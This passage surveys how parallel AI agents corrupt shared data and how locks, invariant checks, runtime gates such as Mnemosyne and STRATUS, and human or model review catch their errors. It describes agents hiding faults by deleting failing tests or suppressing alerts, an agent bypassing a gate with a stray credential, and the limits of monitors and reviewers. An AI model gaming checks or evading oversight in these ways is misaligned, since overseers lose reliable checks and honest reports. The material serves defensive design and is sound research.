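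These conflicts are at least visible. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of two changes that merge without warning. One agent makes a shop's software faster by keeping a temporary copy of each price, and changes the existing update function to clear that copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, but after the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80 and the shop still shows 100.

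Xia and colleagues counted test failures that appeared only when they combined two changes. They built tasks around 12 real Django functions, and GPT-5.5 produced such failures in 105 of 108 runs. In 834 runs based on pairs of real, accepted changes to Django, there was only one such failure. Neither figure shows how often unreviewed parallel work fails, because the researchers designed the first set of tasks to cause such failures, while developers had reviewed the real changes and had probably made them compatible in the process.

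When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 82% of runs on the built tasks succeeded. The message was complete and accurate, which is easier to arrange for a finished change than for one another agent is still working on.

### Locks

A lock on the workbook would prevent the lost update, but B would have to wait while A's model was running. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's attempt to coordinate agents through a shared file with a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some failed to release the lock, and others edited the file without taking it.

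Locks cause less trouble when agents lock tasks instead of data. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program. According to InfoQ (2026), each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents claimed tasks in a shared PostgreSQL database and worked on their own Git branches. A claim needs only a brief database transaction, however long the task takes. The claim stops two agents from doing the same job, but it doesn't stop them from relying on each other's outdated work.

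### Rejecting stale writes

With an optimistic check, agents read and work freely, and the runtime rejects a write if the data it was based on has changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. If any of those files has since changed, STORM rejects the agent's next write and returns the current contents of the file the agent was trying to change, with a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

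In the workbook example, B's save at 10:06 would fail. B would reload the file, find 1,450 for invoice 214 and change only invoice 215. The retry takes little work, but it is unnecessary because the two corrections don't affect each other. A check on individual rows would have allowed both corrections without a retry.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with separate worktrees on 16 programming projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, 82.5% of a project's tests passed with STORM and 63.8% with worktrees. A single agent reached 66.4% at about half STORM's cost per point. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's average was again higher than that of worktrees, but slightly lower than a single agent's. Adding agents is therefore not always worth the coordination it requires.

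### Letting the agent repair the conflict

Unlike a database, an agent can often judge whether a conflict matters. A's correction matters if B's forecast uses the workbook's total, but not if B read the workbook only to find a supplier's address.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, relies on this ability. It ranks the agents before they start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether its work is affected and repairs only the affected part. CoAgent never notifies a higher-ranked agent of a lower-ranked agent's changes. Otherwise, an agent that sets x to half of y and another that sets y to half of x could keep correcting their figures forever.

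CoAgent uses compensations, as a saga does, to reorder changes made in the wrong order. Irreversible actions wait until every higher-ranked agent has committed.

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with an inexpensive DeepSeek model and ten trials per pair. One of the pairs was the Kubernetes example:

| Method | Time in the Kubernetes example | Result | Average speed over ten pairs |
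| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic check | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of all trials ended correctly. Locks saved almost no time because the agents often deadlocked. The optimistic check was slower than sequential work and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because this version restarted the agent's whole task after a conflict. STORM instead rejects a single write. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as sequential work.

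CoAgent's weakness is that it relies on the agent to judge whether a notification matters, and in five of the 100 trials an agent judged wrongly. A stronger model would probably do better, but a lock or an optimistic check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor's developers tolerated some conflicts and a small, steady rate of errors, because requiring fully correct code before every commit badly slowed hundreds of agents. They suggest a clean-up pass before release. That is reasonable for code nobody is using yet, but a payment run could act on a wrong invoice before the clean-up.

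### Two valid branches and a broken budget

Suppose a company has a budget cap of 10,000 and has spent 9,000, of which 5,000 went on travel and 4,000 on equipment. Two agents work in separate branches, and each adds a purchase of 800:

| Version | Travel | Equipment | Total | Within the cap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | Yes |
| Agent A's branch | 5,800 | 4,000 | 9,800 | Yes |
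| Agent B's branch | 5,000 | 4,800 | 9,800 | Yes |
| Merged | 5,800 | 4,800 | 10,600 | No |

The agents changed different cells, so their edits merge without a conflict. This is write skew, in which two transactions read the same data, change different parts of it and together break a rule that each one kept on its own. Mraz and colleagues describe the same problem in code. One agent sees that nothing uses a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds code that uses it.

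A check for overwritten cells misses write skew, but a check for changes to anything each agent read would catch it, because both agents had to read both amounts to calculate the total.

If the budget were a text file containing only the total, both agents would change 9,000 to 9,800. When merging, Git would treat the two changes as the same edit and keep 9,800. The total would appear to respect the cap, but it would leave out one purchase.

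### Which rules survive a merge

In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when separate changes can be merged safely. From a common starting point, a set of transactions may reach two valid states, D₁ and D₂, by way of valid states. The transactions are "invariant confluent" if merging any such D₁ and D₂ always gives another valid state. The purchases in the budget example fail this test because D₁ and D₂ both total 9,800, but merging them gives 10,600, which is over budget.

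Bailis and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it holds, each copy of the data can accept transactions without consulting the others, and the copies can later be merged without breaking the invariant. If it doesn't hold, no system can guarantee this. The answer depends on the operation as well as the rule:

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
| --- | --- | --- |
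| Spending stays below a cap | Add spending | No |
| Spending stays below a cap | Reduce spending | Yes |
| Invoice numbers are unique | Each agent chooses a specific number | No |
| Invoice numbers are unique | Each agent takes numbers from its own range | Yes |
| Every payment refers to an existing invoice | Add a payment | Yes |
| Every payment refers to an existing invoice | Delete an invoice | No |
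| Every payment refers to an existing invoice | Delete an invoice and its payments | Yes |

Many ordinary rules pass. In a standard benchmark of order processing, ten of the twelve invariants needed no coordination.

The two budget agents have to coordinate only briefly. They can work in parallel if the runtime merges one branch at a time and checks the cap against the current total before each merge. The first purchase brings the total to 9,800, and the runtime rejects the second. A verifier for Bauplan's branches would likewise have to take into account whatever other runs had merged in the meantime. Alternatively, the company could give each agent 500 of the remaining 1,000. Each could spend its share without asking, but neither could make a purchase of 800 unless the other gave up part of its share.

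When agents share a budget, somebody still has to decide which purchase matters more. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked for different users and shared resources such as a budget. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Appointing a lead agent and stating the priorities improved the results for the shared budget.

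Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only specified invariants. If nobody has recorded the cap as a rule, the runtime will accept a total of 10,600.

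## What can schema and invariant checks guarantee?

A runtime can enforce a rule such as the 10,000 budget cap only if it has the information the rule depends on. The current total is enough to check the cap. To check that an agent changed only invoice 214, the runtime also needs the workbook as it was before the edit. To check that a manager approved the change first, it needs a record of events.

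### Four kinds of check

- A state check looks at the data as it stands. Types, unique keys, totals and data contracts belong here.
- A change check compares the data before and after an edit. It can require that nothing outside the requested range changed, or that a transfer between accounts left their sum the same.
- A history check looks at the order of events, so it needs a log that the agent can't alter.
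- A comparison check sets the result against a separate one. After a round trip, the document should match the original. After a repair, no test should fail that passed before.

Suppose a manager has approved correcting invoice 214 from 1,540 to 1,450. In the good edit, the agent makes only that change. In the bad edit, it also raises invoice 216 from 300 to 390, so that the workbook's total stays at 98,640.

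| Check | Rule | Good edit | Bad edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Every amount is positive, and the total equals the sum of the amounts | Passes | Passes |
| Change | Only invoice 214 and the total differ, and the total falls by 90 | Passes | Fails |
| History | A manager approved a correction to invoice 214 before the agent saved it | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison | No invoice disagrees with the supplier's statement unless it did so before | Passes | Fails, because invoice 216 now disagrees |

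The state check misses the bad edit because 390 is an allowed value for invoice 216. The history check also misses it, because its rule requires only that an approval came first. Tying the approval to the exact version of the workbook would fix that.

The choice of rule matters as much as the kind of check. A rule that the total must not change is right for a transfer between accounts, but here it would reject the good edit and accept the bad one. The comparison rule would also miss an agent's mistaken change of invoice 214 to 1,405, because the invoice already disagreed with the supplier's statement and the edit adds no new disagreement. The change check catches that error because the total falls by 135.

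### Finding everything a command changed

A change check needs a complete list of changes, and a database can change more than the agent's command specifies. Many databases have triggers, code that runs automatically when a table changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The application has approved only that change, but a trigger also adds a notification to another table. The command reports success, and rereading the invoice shows the expected status.

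With EffectMatch, the application lists the permitted changes before the command runs. The system then runs the command inside an open transaction, records every write and compares the writes with the list. If they match, it commits. In the example they differ, so it rolls back both writes and blocks the later steps that depended on the payment status. EffectMatch also does not run a command if it finds a way for the command to make lasting changes that the system can neither observe nor block.

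A coarse version of the comparison counts the writes of each type to each table. It would accept a correction to invoice 215 when the agent should have corrected invoice 214, since either is one update to the same table. A finer version also compares the rows and values.

In tests on twelve business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every run without an injected fault and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and injected fault. The method depends on writing the approved outcomes separately from the agent's commands, as the researchers did. If the agent derived the approved outcomes from its own command, EffectMatch would only confirm that the agent did what it meant to do.

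### What a monitor can and can't enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that observes each step of a program and stops the program if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, a rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: ¬P(σ[..i] τ)

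Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. If a run breaks the rule, there must be a step after which every continuation also breaks it.

"Never email the supplier before approval" is a safety property. The monitor only has to remember whether the approval has happened and stop the agent if it tries to email first. "The supplier must hear about the correction" is not a safety property, because the agent could always send the email later, so the monitor can never declare the rule broken. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, an agent may change the workbook and then crash or reach its spending cap before it emails the supplier.

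A monitor that can only stop an agent can't enforce atomicity either. When the agent has edited the workbook but not yet updated the database, the run violates the all-or-nothing rule, and it might end there. The monitor would therefore have to block the workbook edit, so the agent could never correct the invoice.

Transactions avoid this because they hold changes back. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor with this power can enforce more than safety properties. The monitor lets the agent proceed as if its actions had taken effect, but withholds them until together they satisfy the rule. A runtime can enforce "no correction without an email to the supplier" by releasing neither until the agent has requested both. It still can't make the agent request them and, like Atomix's gate, it can't hold back an email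 if the program needs the reply.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can block logins for three minutes after a failure. It can't ensure that a delivery follows a request within three minutes, because it can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. Likewise, a runtime can enforce a two-day wait before the first payment to a new bank account, but it can't ensure that invoice 214 is paid within 30 days. It can only alert a person before that deadline.

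### Mnemosyne

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) applies a gate to every change an agent tries to make permanent. The model may propose any change, but only a deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict for the same input, can approve it.

The Mnemosyne paper uses the example of a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father's flight is late, so an agent rearranges the afternoon's drives. The new plan is well formed, but it schedules a rush-hour drive using the travel time for an empty road, and it leaves out the grandmother's pickup. An ordinary database would store this plan. Mnemosyne rejects it because the drive can't be completed in the time allowed and the pickup, an accepted commitment, is missing.

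The gate works in five steps:

1. It reads the proposal and checks its unique keys and its conflict scope, the set of records that competing proposals may not change independently.
2. It works out the current state from a permanent log of accepted changes, leaving out any that later entries have compensated for or replaced.
3. It applies the declared constraints. These cover matters such as which status may follow which, whether the proposal's assumptions still hold, and whether undoing one step would strand another that depends on it.
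4. If two proposals overlap, it puts them in order or rejects one.
5. It adds an accepted change to the log and updates the current state in one atomic operation. For a rejected proposal, it records the reason.

Emails and other external effects stay in an outbox until after the commit. If a correction to invoice 214 depends on the invoice being unpaid, the gate rejects the correction once a payment run has settled the invoice. For the shared budget, the conflict scope would be the whole budget.

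### The theorem and its assumptions

Chang and Geng call the set of declared constraints C. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Models, solvers and other sources of proposals can only propose.
- The only way to extend the log is to add a change that the gate has admitted.
- The gate admits only changes that satisfy C in the current state.

Under these assumptions, the committed state is correct relative to C however skilled or honest the proposer is, so even a malicious model can't commit a change that C forbids. The proof is by induction on the length of the log. The log starts empty or with trusted entries. If all the entries so far satisfy C, the next one must too, because the gate has checked it. A better model still gets more useful work accepted.

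Chang and Geng describe this proof as deliberately simple, and the harder part is making its assumptions true. They tested their Python program for ways around the gate but did not prove that none exist. An agent that finds a stray credential, as PocketOS's agent did, can bypass the gate. The constraints also have to be right, since the gate can't detect a hazard that C leaves out.

A second theorem covers proposals that arrive at the same time. The accepted changes have the same result as if they were applied one at a time in some order, provided that the declared conflict scopes include every possible conflict. If nobody declares that travel and equipment share a budget, the two purchases can still exceed the cap together.

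### How Mnemosyne performed

Chang and Geng compared Mnemosyne with simplified systems that gave proposals too much authority. Four of their nine safety benchmarks show the pattern:

| Situation | Invalid changes committed by the weakest system | By Mnemosyne | Valid changes Mnemosyne committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted sources propose changes | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| 80 simultaneous proposals for a limited resource | 48 | 0 | 32 |
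| Repairs that hide a fault | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Duplicate, outdated or malformed entries | 64 | 0 | 64 |

The theorem predicts these zeros. They show that the program applies its rules in these cases, but not that the rules are complete. The competing systems were permissive by design, so the size of the gap means little.

A comparison with Temporal, the durable execution engine, is fairer but has only four cases. With ordinary checks on format, status and duplicates, Temporal committed the one valid change and all three faulty ones. With Mnemosyne's gate added, it committed only the valid one. Developers could write the same rules in Temporal themselves.

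Chang and Geng also tested the gate on 80 live proposals for scheduling jobs on machines, from four model set-ups: Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek. Forty were initial plans, and the other 40 were repairs after a disruption to work already under way. The gate admitted 24 of the repairs and rejected 16, four of them for explicit safety reasons. One of those four altered two steps when the limit was one. The models' proposals were often unusable, but the gate kept invalid commits out of the log in all 80 cases. "Invalid" here means breaking the declared rules, so this result is little evidence of whether the admitted schedules were good.

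The gate reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6% in tests with 1,000 to 10,000 operations on a local database. This is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model. The tests also slowed markedly as the log grew, with or without the gate. Chang and Geng did not test a production workload.

Mnemosyne also limits how much a repair may change when an accepted plan becomes impossible. After a simulated machine breakdown, its repair method changed an average of 7.2 operations across six schedules, while recalculating the whole schedule changed 59.8. Full recalculation produced shorter schedules, so the smaller repair is better only if avoiding disruption matters more than finishing sooner. Both kinds of repair still have to pass the gate.

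### A repair may not hide the fault

Checks introduce a new kind of failure, in which an agent removes the check or its warning instead of fixing the problem. An agent asked to make a failing test pass can delete the test. Similarly, a nightly accounting report might flag an invoice that doesn't match the supplier's statement. An agent told to clear the report could correct the invoice or delete the flag, and the next report would look clean either way.

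Mnemosyne has a rule against this, which Chang and Geng call evidence-preserving repair. When evidence of a fault triggers a repair, the gate admits the repair only if the fault is resolved under the declared constraints or the evidence remains in force and open to inspection. The agent may therefore remove the flag only after the invoice agrees with the statement. Archiving the flag isn't enough, because it has to stay active until the gate has verified the repair.

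In the benchmark, the 20 faulty repairs deleted failing tests, suppressed alerts, reversed diagnostic records or hid broken rules. Two systems without the rule, one of them an ordinary workflow system, each accepted all 20. Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted the eight genuine repairs.

The rule needs a program that can check whether the fault is gone. For invoice 214, it can compare two amounts, but there may be no such test for a complaint that "the totals look wrong". In that case, Chang and Geng say the runtime should keep the evidence, reject the repair, or pass it to a person.

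### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Sometimes an agent starts from a state that already violates an invariant. A failing cloud service, for example, can't satisfy "every machine is healthy" until the repair is complete, so a check that required this would block every partial improvement. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the service with its starting state and allows changes as long as it ends up no worse.

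STRATUS measures how bad a state s is with a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete outage counts as infinitely bad. Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS saves the state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. It commits if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise it undoes the commands in reverse order. The paper illustrates the rule with these cases:

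| Attempted repair | Severity during the attempt | Decision | Final severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade the software in stages | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

Allowing a temporary rise matters, because many repairs have to take part of a service offline first.

The STRATUS paper proves that the severity, measured between transactions, never exceeds its starting value b. The proof is again by induction. A committed repair can't raise the severity, and an aborted one restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the second assumption, STRATUS refuses or replaces actions it can't reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.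 Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when applications have their own data or contact outside services.

The guarantee has three limits. In the third case, the severity of 30 is hidden from other agents, but it still affects customers using the live service. The proof also depends on the service staying unchanged between repairs, although a failing service can get worse by itself. And because the measure counts alerts, an agent could lower it by switching one off. STRATUS makes this harder by also testing user requests and the health of components before it declares a failure resolved, but it has no rule like Mnemosyne's to protect the alert.

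Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures. It repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next-best agent. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because, in eight problems, STRATUS restarted the failing parts one by one. Restarting cleared the simulated faults, but it wouldn't clear a real configuration error.

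The AIOpsLab tests also isolated the effect of undo:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures repaired | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undo after a failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and a stronger model would presumably need fewer attempts, but the gap between nine and three is large.

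### When a model does the checking

Many tasks have no exact test of success. A program can verify that a report's total equals the sum of its rows, but not easily that the agent chose the right rows for "unpaid invoices from last spring". Sun and colleagues therefore let models judge part of the work. Their redefined ACID properties work as follows:

- Semantic atomicity means that a task's effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed.
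- Semantic consistency means that the result fits the request, the constraints and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time.
- Semantic isolation means that simultaneous tasks don't interfere with one another's reasoning or results.
- Semantic durability means that committed results survive together with their evidence, outside the model's context.

The ACID-Agent system analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the files, writes and runs code, then validates the result. It retries a cycle up to twice and keeps failed attempts out of its memory and saved workspace.

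Validation in ACID-Agent combines ordinary error messages, a model's review of the work and a measure of confidence. The confidence in a piece of text is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. ACID-Agent calculates this for the important parts of the code twice, with and without the evidence from its exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again. The agent also compares the choices it made, such as which rows to include, with alternatives it found while exploring. A small local model, Qwen3-0.6B, supplies the probabilities because the large models' services don't provide them.

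On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored higher than Claude Code with both models tested:

| Model | Claude Code | ACID-Agent | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 10.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 points |

Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement, but that figure is a gain in percentage points, and it applies to the weaker model. With GLM-5.2, the gain was less than a third as large, and the average cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61. The experiments also don't show how much the confidence measure contributes, because no test removed only that measure. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts were allowed to affect later ones, so ordinary isolation accounts for a good part of the benefit.

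Even a large gain would not amount to a guarantee. The measure shows how well a text fits the evidence according to a small model, not whether the evidence is right. If the agent misreads a scanned invoice as 1,405, that misreading makes 1,405 more likely and raises the confidence. Retries also give wrong answers more chances to pass an unreliable check. If the agent keeps producing wrong answers and the check lets each one through with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one gets through in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

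A model's judgement is safer as an additional reason to stop than as permission to commit. In Mnemosyne, a model's explanation can accompany a proposal as evidence, but it can't get the proposal through the gate. For invoice 214, the runtime could require the exact change check to pass and also send the correction to a person if a model doubts the amount.

### Who writes the rules?

Someone who knows the business has to decide what counts as valid. A database designer can require positive amounts, but only the accounts department knows whether a credit note may be negative. Chang and Geng treat writing a faithful set of constraints as part of building the application. For their tests with separate approvals, Zhang and colleagues wrote the task requirements by hand and used business rules to calculate the permitted result for each case.

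Translating a plain requirement into a program can also introduce errors. Schneider discusses the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, whoever writes the check has to identify every way to send a message, including obscure ones. If the check covers an agent's email tool but not a script that contacts the mail server, the agent can pass the check and still send a message after reading a file.

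Software can suggest rules from existing data. Daikon, a research tool from around 2000, records a program's values over many runs and reports conditions that held every time. Applied to old invoices, the same method might find that amounts are always positive, that invoice numbers never repeat and that no amount exceeds 9,800. The first two may be real rules, but the third may only reflect the purchases so far, and enforcing it would block a legitimate invoice for 12,000. An error can also become a rule if the old data repeats it. For example, if every past invoice from one supplier has the wrong tax rate, the inferred rule will reject the correct rate.

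A model can use a written policy or the user's request to draft rules that can't be derived from the data alone. But if it makes the same mistake in both the rule and the edit, the check will pass. For example, an agent that misreads invoice "214" as "241" may write a rule that only invoice 241 can change, then edit that invoice. There is little evidence on how good such rules are in these systems. Sun and colleagues use model-written tests to validate the reusable skills they give their agent, but don't report an error rate for the tests. Chang and Geng leave the automatic writing of preventive rules to future work.

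It is still reasonably safe to let a model add restrictions. Schneider's analysis implies that a stricter safety rule can't cause a violation of the original one, because it only rules out more runs. If the rules people wrote stay in force, a bad new rule can block useful work but can't allow anything they forbid. Replacing or relaxing a rule is riskier because it can allow what the rule used to forbid. In Mnemosyne, learned components can't weaken the constraints unless the gate admits that change too, and a company could require a person to approve it.

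Before relying on a rule, its author can test it on past edits that people accepted, to see which ones it would have wrongly blocked, and on copies of those edits with deliberate errors, to see which ones it misses. For invoice 214, the errors could include a change to invoice 216, a missing approval and a deleted warning. Schneider also recommends formal analysis of the rules. Sheng and colleagues used this kind of analysis to find that Bauplan could merge part of a failed run.

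## How much does reviewing a diff catch?

A person who reads a diff can notice errors that no rule forbids because nobody expected them, but only if the diff shows them and the person is paying attention.

### What a diff shows and what it hides

The correction to invoice 214 looks different in each kind of artifact. In a text file, a line diff marks the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign:

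```
- 214, unpaid, 1540
+ 214, unpaid, 1450
```

For a workbook the diff lists cells, and for a database it lists rows:

| Diff | Location | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell | Invoice sheet, C15 | 1,540 | 1,450 |
| Cell | Invoice sheet, C40 (total) | 98,640 | 98,550, same formula |
| Row | Payments table, invoice 214, amount | 1,540 | 1,450 |

All three make the change easy to find, but none shows whether 1,450 is right, and a diff with 1,405 instead would look just as tidy.

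A line diff handles moved text badly. If the agent moves 40 invoices to the end of a file and alters one amount, the diff shows 40 removed lines and 40 added ones, with the altered digit somewhere among them. A cell diff that lists only edited cells leaves out formula results that changed on other sheets, while one that lists every changed result can make the edit itself hard to find. A broad database update produces too many rows to read. Suppose the agent changes the tax rate on 3,000 invoices and the amount on one. A reviewer who reads only the first 20 rows will probably approve the update. If the runtime groups identical changes, the diff takes two lines, and the changed amount is easy to see.

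The email to the supplier doesn't appear in any of these diffs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about coding agents, whose commands can delete data or expose secrets without the resulting code showing it.

A diff can also show that an agent did too little. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that visualizes changes to a program's structure. One user had asked an agent to split some code into new modules and saw in the tool that none had appeared. The user then ran the code and found that the agent had broken it. Other users checked whether an agent had stayed within its task. This evidence is qualitative, so it gives no catch rate.

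### Approving each action or the combined result

A user can approve each action before the agent takes it, or approve the combined result before the runtime commits it.

Approving each action before it runs can stop an irreversible effect, and it works even if the runtime can't stage changes. But the user sees only the command, so a request to run "fix_invoice.py" doesn't show whether the script changes one invoice or all of them. Approving the result lets the user see the workbook cell, the database row and the draft email together, and takes one decision instead of many. It requires a runtime that holds back every effect until the user approves, as Cordon does, and it doesn't work for actions that have to take effect sooner.

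People seem to think harder about larger decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the 97% isn't proof of carelessness by itself. But in the survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

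Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check blocked it in 937 (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. They refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

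Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people may be more careful with their own company's accounts. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it would be unlikely to stop an agent from writing 1,405 in a cell. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

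### How people review agents' code

Developers usually review an agent's work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61.4%. People took part in reviewing about 16% of the total, including reviews they shared with AI tools.

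That low figure partly reflects which projects the agents contributed to. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on people's.

Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, in 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Their approval rate for agent pull requests rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. The pattern fits habituation,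 but Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code had improved, since all four main agents received updates that year.

Reviewers have since come to comment less on human-written code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories, most of them from AI developers. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on those that didn't.

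Some faulty changes get through review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports tests of 30 speed optimizations that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests.

Reviewers also reject good work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. LeadDev reports that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Human review therefore finds problems that tests miss, but a different reviewer would have accepted some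 of the rejected changes.

### How many errors careful reviewers find

Approval rates don't show what share of the errors a reviewer finds. To measure that, researchers plant errors and count how many people catch.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about their results. They then inspected it again in groups of three, and the groups caught 83%. The group meetings only pooled errors that members had already found. If the members' misses had been independent, pooling would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so a second reviewer adds less than one might expect.

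These students had to search a whole spreadsheet. A diff would have shown them the changed cells, which should help reviewers catch a mistyped amount but not an invoice the agent failed to change.

More recent work suggests that reviewers rely heavily on visible signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed them. A wrong invoice amount entered by an agent is also a silent defect.

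Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them inspect it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it had this label, but their eye movements did not show a more thorough inspection. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

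### Reviewing with another model

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace humans in reviewing other agents' work. It points out that a person reads a diff, whereas an agent can also read the complete files, the tests and the project's history. That would help with effects that a diff hides, but a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that made the change.

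*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, both caught 52% of the errors they found between them. When different models did, both caught 37% to 46%. Different models therefore share many blind spots, but fewer than two sessions with one model. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

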